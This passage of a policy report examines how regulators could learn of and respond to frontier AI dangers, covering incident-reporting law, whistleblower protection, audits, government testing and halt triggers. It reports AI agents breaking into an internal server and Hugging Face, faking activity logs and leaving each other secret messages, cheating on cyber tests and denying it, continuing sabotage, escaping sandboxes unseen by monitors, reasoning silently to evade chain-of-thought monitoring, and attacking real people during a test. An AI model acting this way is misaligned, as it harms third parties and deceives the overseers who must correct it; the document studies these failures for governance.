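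OpenAI had two more warnings. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, OpenAI found that they had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

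The agents were back on the internet the next day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and published a first account on 21 July. Its full report came out on 26 August. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

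No state law seems to have required OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply.

KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute better. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill on a set task. They see two other obstacles to treating the incident as reportable. The agents may have used every available means to solve the task without deceiving anyone, and it is hard to show that a break-in with limited damage "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Under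 this definition, a company must settle such questions before it knows whether it must report to the state, and that may take weeks of investigation.

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the definition is the same. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU's AI Act, because an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models already there. The exemption may not cover the actions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model that played a smaller part, if OpenAI had already placed it on the European market. Even then, the Commission could not have enforced the reporting duty in July, because its enforcement powers began in August.

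OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Officials may therefore have known more than the public, but they depended on the company's willingness to tell them.

### When would a regulator have known?

If the law had required a report whenever an AI system got around its developer's controls, even if nobody was harmed, the report's due date would have depended on which warning counted as the start of the reporting period. The table shows the due date for each warning at OpenAI under New York's 72-hour limit, the Code of Practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and California's 15-day limit.

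| What OpenAI had noticed | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Takeover of an internal server, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the reporting period started only when OpenAI made the connection, every deadline would have fallen after the company's public statement, and the regulator could have learned as much from the news. If it started in late May, even California's deadline would have given the regulator a month's warning. If it started with the alert of 27 June or 5 July, a report within five days would have arrived before the attack, but one after 15 days would not.

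An early report might still have misled its readers. On 5 July the people in charge thought they had a compromised server, and a short report would probably have described only that. To see the larger danger, the regulator would have needed to ask what the agents had been doing on the server and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to investigate because officials often don't know which details they need until after a serious event.

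A wide definition also covers many trivial cases. AI models often cheat on tests, usually by simple shortcuts such as looking up an answer, and a small office could soon have more reports than it can read. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That concern is reasonable, but it supports short reports more than a narrow definition. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief notices or periodic, combined reports for most events, with fast and detailed reports only for the most serious. They would include events that are unexpected, reveal an advanced capability in a dangerous field or expose a security failure. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify on all three grounds.

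Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. Since July, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these. A company that volunteers such information also attracts more criticism than a competitor that keeps quiet, a disadvantage that a general duty to report would remove.

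Companies also differ in how well prepared they are to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) covers company procedures. OpenAI described formal response plans with on-call staff and set thresholds for escalation, while the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's plans did not stop the warnings of May and June from going astray, so a written procedure offers only limited reassurance.

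### Whistleblowers and dangers that break no law

Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' unauthorised activity more than six weeks before the attack. An employee who worried about it could in principle have told the state, but whether the law protected them would have depended on their job.

SB 53 gives special protection to California employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not punish them for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager with evidence of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on its response. Other California employees must rely on an older law, which protects them if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a statute or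 regulation.

This leaves a gap when a company does something dangerous but legal, which is easy in a field with so few safety laws. An engineer outside the risk team who told the state about the agents' messages in May might have had no protection, unless OpenAI had also broken its own framework or some other law. To be protected, a member of the risk team would have had to connect the messages with a possible catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. Late changes to the bill helped create this gap by narrowing the group of protected employees, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

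AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, proposes a broader rule in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). The rule would protect anyone who discloses a danger to public health and safety, as New York's general whistleblower law does. If legislators insist on a catastrophic threshold, AIWI still advises against listing the ways a catastrophe could happen, as SB 53 does, because the list may omit the one that occurs. A broader rule will protect some employees who turn out to be wrong. Their mistakes will do fairly little harm if they report in confidence to a regulator, who can check the claim before acting on it.

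Europe's whistleblower protections cover more subjects but don't reach most American staff. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU Whistleblowing Directive. They can report to the European AI Office through an online tool.

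### Outside audits

All these channels depend on what a company or its employees choose to say. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and reported the incidents it should have. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Illinois will be the first state to require these audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

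After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the investigators' access covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the sightings in May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

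A regulator deciding whether to let testing resume would want to know those things. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the investigators had done a good job but pointed out that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, and members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records with little success. An audit law therefore has to specify who sets the scope, because if the company does, the audit may be accurate and still leave out the most important questions.

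Even a thorough yearly audit would be too slow to catch an attack that unfolded over a few days. It is more useful for checking whether the faster reporting channels work, for instance by comparing a company's internal alerts with the reports it sent to the government.

### How California is carrying out its law

By August 2026 the legislators who oversaw SB 53 could not tell how well it was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". One difficulty is that an absence of reports could mean either that there were no qualifying incidents or that companies failed to report them.

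*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, describes SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify what the companies say. Singer and colleagues find the verification side underdeveloped. They argue that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents, and that it still has to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. They nevertheless regard the law as a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policy. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One went to the Office of Emergency Services, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser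 went to OpenAI.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. But for regulation to work as a backstop, the regulator needs to know about immediate dangers as well as have evidence for improving future laws.

The rules may change soon. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, beginning in January 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked in August for SB 53 to cover serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That change would cover OpenAI's own incident, which the law missed, as long as "serious" is not again defined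 to require deaths.

On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to toughen the law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. Evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the warnings of May and June without waiting for the company to decide that it had something to report.

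Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This could undo some of these requirements, though nobody has formally introduced the bill. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

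## How governments test models, and what the tests miss

Government testers examine models directly, so they may find dangers that companies missed or chose not to report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science ministry, and CAISI in the United States do much of this work. Both depend on companies to provide their models voluntarily.

### How testers get access

Testing before release starts with an agreement between the developer and the government. For its most demanding tests, AISI uses a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. These tests show what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its safeguards, which a test of the public version might not show.

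CAISI's voluntary agreements with the major American developers focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a larger scheme to these agreements. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its public release, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the scheme, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm. The scheme covers only "covered frontier models", and the developer and the government decide together whether a model under development qualifies. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the detailed framework was ready, though the official who confirmed this did not describe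 its contents.

Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that licenses medicines. Tech Policy Press points out that the final order explicitly rules this out, as it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The order therefore gives the government no power to block a release after a bad test result. The government would have to use some other power, as it did ten days later when it turned to export controls.

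In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Only American organisations could examine the model. British officials had particular reason to test it, because Anthropic had built it for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two fields in which AISI looks for dangerous capabilities. AISI did test the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release.

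Germany has a new institute of its own, and on 30 June 2026 Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. A month earlier, AISI had agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Such agreements could help when a company gives access to only one government, if that government is free to pass on what it finds.

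### What the tests cover and how testers score them

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the time of its first public report on trends. It lists cyber, chemistry and biology among its subjects, and also studies whether models deceive or sabotage the people they work for.

Cyber tests are the easiest to score. The tester sets up a simulated network, tells the model to retrieve protected data from it, and repeats the test many times. The score is how often the model succeeds and how much time and money each success takes. In biology, testers cannot let a model make a weapon, so they rely on its answers to difficult questions and its help with harmless laboratory tasks. These results are more open to dispute as evidence of what a real attacker could do with the model.

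Tests for sabotage measure how a model tends to behave. In one set of tests, AISI had models act as research agents inside a simulated AI company and counted how often they continued sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI advised caution about these results because its methods were still in development and covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

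If testers count only successes, cheating will make a model look more skilled than it is, although a willingness to cheat is an important result in itself. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it. In one case, the testers had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its counts as a minimum because the monitor can miss some cheating.

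The developer and the government usually see the results first. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it shared its findings mostly with them for its first two years. It now publishes more, while the American benchmarks are classified. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning useful methods and developers from training their models on the tests, but it also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

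### The December 2026 cyber test

The clearest warning so far came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger defences and, unlike the old one, no deliberately planted way in.

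Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The newer model needed less than 40% of the time and money its predecessor needed. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy.

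Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that capability rose sharply within a few months, but because of these limits it does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-guarded company.

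A test like this can still miss a danger if the tester chooses an easier or harder target. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's paper, reports that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so the findings don't contradict each other. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends largely on hardened targets, so a regulator with only Irregular's result could have decided that the model did not meet it.

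AISI also has to keep building new tests. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of one test network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once every new model can break into a network, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. A 30-day review window leaves enough time to run existing tests, but not to build one that takes five months. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that the cost of compute is putting pressure on testers.

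Testing can also do damage. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and AISI did not publish the model's Zero Energy results until almost three months after the release.

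### Signs that safety research has fallen behind

Zero Energy gives a regulator good evidence about capability. To know whether safety research has fallen behind, the regulator also needs evidence about safety and a way to compare the two.

Capability is easier to track. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest cyber tasks that a model can usually complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the time would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond the faster trend, though this may be a one-time jump.

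AISI tracks "monitorability", or how well a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

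According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the AISI study found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot detect steps that a model never writes down.

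In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

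| Indicator | Earlier result | Later result | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time for the length of cyber tasks | 8 months | 4.7 months, then faster | Faster growth in capability |
| Break-ins to Zero Energy | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Every completed run (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) | Higher capability |
| Cases in which the model continued sabotage | 3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | None (Claude Opus 4.7) | Better behaviour |
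| Attempted escapes that the monitor missed | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Weaker oversight |
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working | 6 minutes | 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | Higher capability, weaker oversight |

The safety indicators suggest that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, a pattern that Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also describes. Someone who trusts the good behaviour will think that safety research is doing fairly well, while someone who suspects that the models are hiding worse behaviour will give more weight to the growing difficulty of monitoring. No formula for combining the indicators can settle this disagreement, because it would have to assume whether the good behaviour is genuine.

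Capability and safety also lack a common unit. Researchers can measure capability in hours of human work, but nobody knows how much safety each extra hour requires. The amount surely rises, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but each incident does three times the harm, its safety score doubles while the expected harm rises by 50%. As Gan pointed out, nobody has measured how quickly research provides protection either.

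The companies also hold much of the evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers routinely publish five kinds of information about chains of thought, including whether the reasoning faithfully reflects what the model is doing and how much it helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. At least one leading developer has published each kind, so the proposal is practical. The paper also recommends outside audits, because the current figures come largely from the developers' own tests. A government could adopt these indicators and keep them separate, rather than combining them into a single score, to see whether several were getting worse at once. It would still have to decide how much deterioration was too much.

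### What a reassuring result is worth

Good results in a safety test are less convincing if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

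A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same either way. Anthropic's own, stricter measure uses tools that examine the model's internal workings, and counts only cases in which awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. Such cases made up 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three recent models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

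A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects no test in any of 100 runs, the tester has a 99.4 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it detects a test in 96 of them, only the other four can reveal misbehavior, and the chance falls to about 19 percent. An official who initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 10 percent could lower that estimate to less than 0.1 percent after a clean result in the first case, but only to about 8 percent in the second. At the second detection rate, the tester would need 2,500 runs to get 100 in which the model did not detect a test.

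This is the worst case. If awareness of the test had no effect on behaviour, the clean result would keep its full value. A regulator cannot currently tell where between these two cases a given model falls. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers studied the July incident, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

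Evaluation awareness is a much weaker reason to discount a bad result than a good one. In the July test, the model's actions affected real people who it believed were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

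Monitoring a model after release can fill some of the gap, because real use does not have to be simulated. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that even a flawless test before release captures a model at only one moment, but it also finds that the current system has little ability to observe models in use. For a model that could cause irreversible harm, monitoring after release may also come too late.

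### Tests and safety research can fail together

The tests for deception and sabotage come from the same safety research whose failure the backstop is meant to guard against. To build a good test, researchers need to know how a model might deceive them and what its reasoning or internal workings would look like if it did. Without that knowledge, developers may be unable to make a model safe, and regulators may be unable to tell that it is dangerous. A clean result could mean either that the model was safe or that the tests were too weak. In the earlier calculation of a backstop's value, weak testing alone halved the chance that the backstop would work.

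Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based partly on its alignment assessment. It lists as limitations that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. A government that relied on similar tests would have the same limitations, so its agreement with the company would add little independent evidence.

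However, the failures need not happen together, because finding a fault is often easier than fixing it. AISI could show that models cheat without knowing how to stop them. Some failures are obvious without a sophisticated test, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Around the time of an earlier AISI report, Jordan Taylor, who worked on AISI's monitorability study, gave a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. Taylor thought this might become much harder as models improved.

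*Loss of Oversight*, the earlier report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts and came out in May 2026, before the weakening that AISI measured in December. Shared failure is a bigger problem with capable models that can hide their misbehavior than with careless ones that misbehave openly. A backstop matters most for the capable models, since nobody needs a subtle test to notice the careless ones.

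### Acting on capability, or on a lack of proof

One reply is that a regulator could restrict any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, however well aligned it seems, without having to measure safety. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is a capability threshold of this kind. It applies to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

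Testing what a model can do makes the regulator much less dependent on safety research. Even a model that can fake good behavior cannot fake breaking into a network that it is unable to enter. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the regulator can tell that the model is good at hacking without a theory of its motives.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model might deliberately do badly or testers might fail to bring out its full ability. A capability score also doesn't show whether a model has good safeguards or none. OpenAI released both Astra models despite their "Critical" rating because it judged that safeguards could make this acceptable. A regulator with a strict capability limit would have blocked both, which would also have prevented any defensive use of their skills. As other developers caught up, it would have had to block their models too. That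 might be justified for the most dangerous capabilities, but it amounts to a general halt at a set level of capability, and governments would have to defend it on those terms.

The other reply is to require the developer to prove in a safety case that the model is safe, and to withhold permission if it can't. This deals with shared failure more directly, because when the science is too weak to show that a model is safe, regulators hold it back instead of letting it through. The drawback is that even harmless models face the long wait that Winter and Bullock object to.

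Officials must still be able to judge the proof. They may be able to spot a missing step without knowing how to supply it, which is easier than doing the research themselves. But they will need more than the developer's summary. When METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report, it worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Even so, reviewers without access to the model or the original data could not have repeated the tests the argument relied on.

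The two approaches work better together. A capability test can identify the few models dangerous enough to need a proof of safety, so developers can release other models without one. It also gives regulators a sound reason to impose a halt, even when their tests of behaviour are poor. It helps much less with lifting the halt, because the model will be just as capable as before and regulators will need evidence of safety they can trust.

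## When the regulator should act, and how quickly

Officials need a rule for deciding when evidence about a model is strong enough to act on. The trigger can be the size of a training run, a measured capability, an incident, a developer's failure to make a safety case, or an official's judgement. Whichever trigger they use, officials will sometimes stop a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one.

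| Trigger | What sets it off | False alarm | Missed danger | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or cost | A training run above a set size | A large but harmless model | A dangerous model that was cheap to train | Badly, because training methods improve |
| Measured capability | A test score or an expert's finding | A capable model with good safeguards | A hidden ability, or one nobody tested | Fairly well, if testers keep replacing their tests |
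| Incident | Harm or a near miss | An alarming event with a trivial cause | An unreported incident, or a first incident that is already a catastrophe | Well, though reports multiply as use grows |
| Safety case | A missing or unconvincing argument | A safe model whose developer cannot prove it | A persuasive argument that is wrong | Well, if reviewers keep up with the science |
| Official's judgement | Whatever persuades the official | A halt for mistaken or political reasons | Inaction through ignorance or pressure | Depends on who holds the office |

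### Choosing a trigger

A developer knows before training begins whether a run will pass a limit on compute or cost, so the regulator can act before the model exists. But such a limit measures what goes into a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. California's SB 1047, for example, set a threshold of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and that December DeepSeek released its base model, whose final training run cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but the bill also counted only the computing cost of training.

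A limit on compute alone would also have missed DeepSeek's model. By the usual estimate, its training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The example shows that a model close to the best of its day could fall far below the bill's threshold within three months of the veto. Nobody has shown that the model could cause a catastrophe, so the example doesn't prove that the bill would have let a disaster through.

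The same limit also catches more harmless models over time, because companies spend more on training and ordinary products cross it. Qiao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute. They add that the boundary also moves with the tools and permissions a model receives, which training compute doesn't measure. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must report and submit to tests, but a poor reason by itself to order a halt.

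A measured capability is a more direct sign of danger, but it is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds, but its staff were unsure whether the models had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

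An incident is better evidence than a test score that something can go wrong in the real world, but officials have to agree on what counts as an incident. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents operators must report. A halt that depended on a similarly vague term could be delayed by the same kind of dispute. And if the incident is an irreversible catastrophe, a halt triggered by it would come too late.

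Official judgement can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, as the government tried to do with its export controls in June, but it is the hardest trigger for companies to predict. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examine this trade-off for AI regulation in general in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. They recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them.

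Relying on principles is sensible for everyday supervision, but officials may have only days to decide on a halt, and arguments over how a principle applies could use up that time. A regulator could use a specific rule to start a short halt, then judge whether to extend it. The rule would only need to be roughly right, since a mistaken halt would last days instead of months.

### If-then commitments and the burden of proof

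An if-then commitment attaches an action to a trigger. If a model can do something dangerous, the developer must have a particular safeguard in place or stop. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this pattern in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic described the levels it expected to reach soon in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

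The if-then pattern worked where somebody knew what the safeguard should be. Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to develop better ones. A regulatory backstop has to cover the levels for which Anthropic did not specify safeguards. At those levels, the regulator can only require a halt, because nobody can yet specify a safeguard that would be enough.

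Much then depends on what happens when nobody can tell whether the "if" is true. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, an ambiguous result lets the developer continue. If the developer has to prove that it is safe, the same result stops the model. Suppose that halting a harmless model costs 1 and failing to halt a dangerous one costs *L*. A halt is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than

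1 / (1 + *L*)

If a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a needless halt, officials should act once the probability of danger passes about 2 percent. Requiring them to wait until danger was more likely than not would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

The formula also shows how good a test must be for a clean result to justify release. In the earlier example of evaluation awareness, the official's suspicion after a clean result was about 8 percent if the model usually detected the test, and less than 0.1 percent if it never did. With a limit of 2 percent, the official should keep the model on hold in the first case and release it in the second. A shorter halt does less harm than an indefinite one, so a regulator can justify it on weaker evidence.

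OpenAI used something close to this reasoning in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that a few days of tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill in Astra, its next model. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Because doubt was enough to trigger stricter security and monitoring, these measures began about 25 days earlier than if OpenAI had waited for confirmation.

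A company can take precautions of this kind without convincing anyone else. Anthropic also added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it found that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A regulator that had to persuade a court or a minister would have the same trouble, unless the law already put the burden of proof on the developer.

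A safety case is the usual way to place it there. The closest thing to one in current company policy is the "strong argument" that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends for every frontier developer. The required argument depends on the danger:

- For chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that neither its products nor stolen weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.
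- For sabotage by the AI systems themselves, a simple argument that the systems lack the necessary skill may be enough at first. Later the developer would probably need evidence from monitoring, limits on access, and tests of whether its models tend to deceive people.
- For a model that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, the developer should also consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence, because they may have done much of the research behind it.

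Anthropic says one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. It therefore thinks outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make the case and which arguments are good enough. If developers decided these things themselves, they would not really bear the burden of proof.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

The burden of proof can also shift when a deadline passes. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, published in June 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

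Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If three models arrived in a month when CAISI could evaluate only two, one would be released unexamined, and nothing in the plan ensures that it would be the least dangerous. A developer that expected a bad result would also have a reason to submit its model when the queue was long. The blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability doesn't undo a catastrophe.

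American drug law once had a similar clause. From 1938 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the regulator intervened. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, doubted the evidence for thalidomide. She held it back by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The old rule had stopped thalidomide only because one official persisted in using a technicality. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug needed the regulator's approval before sale.

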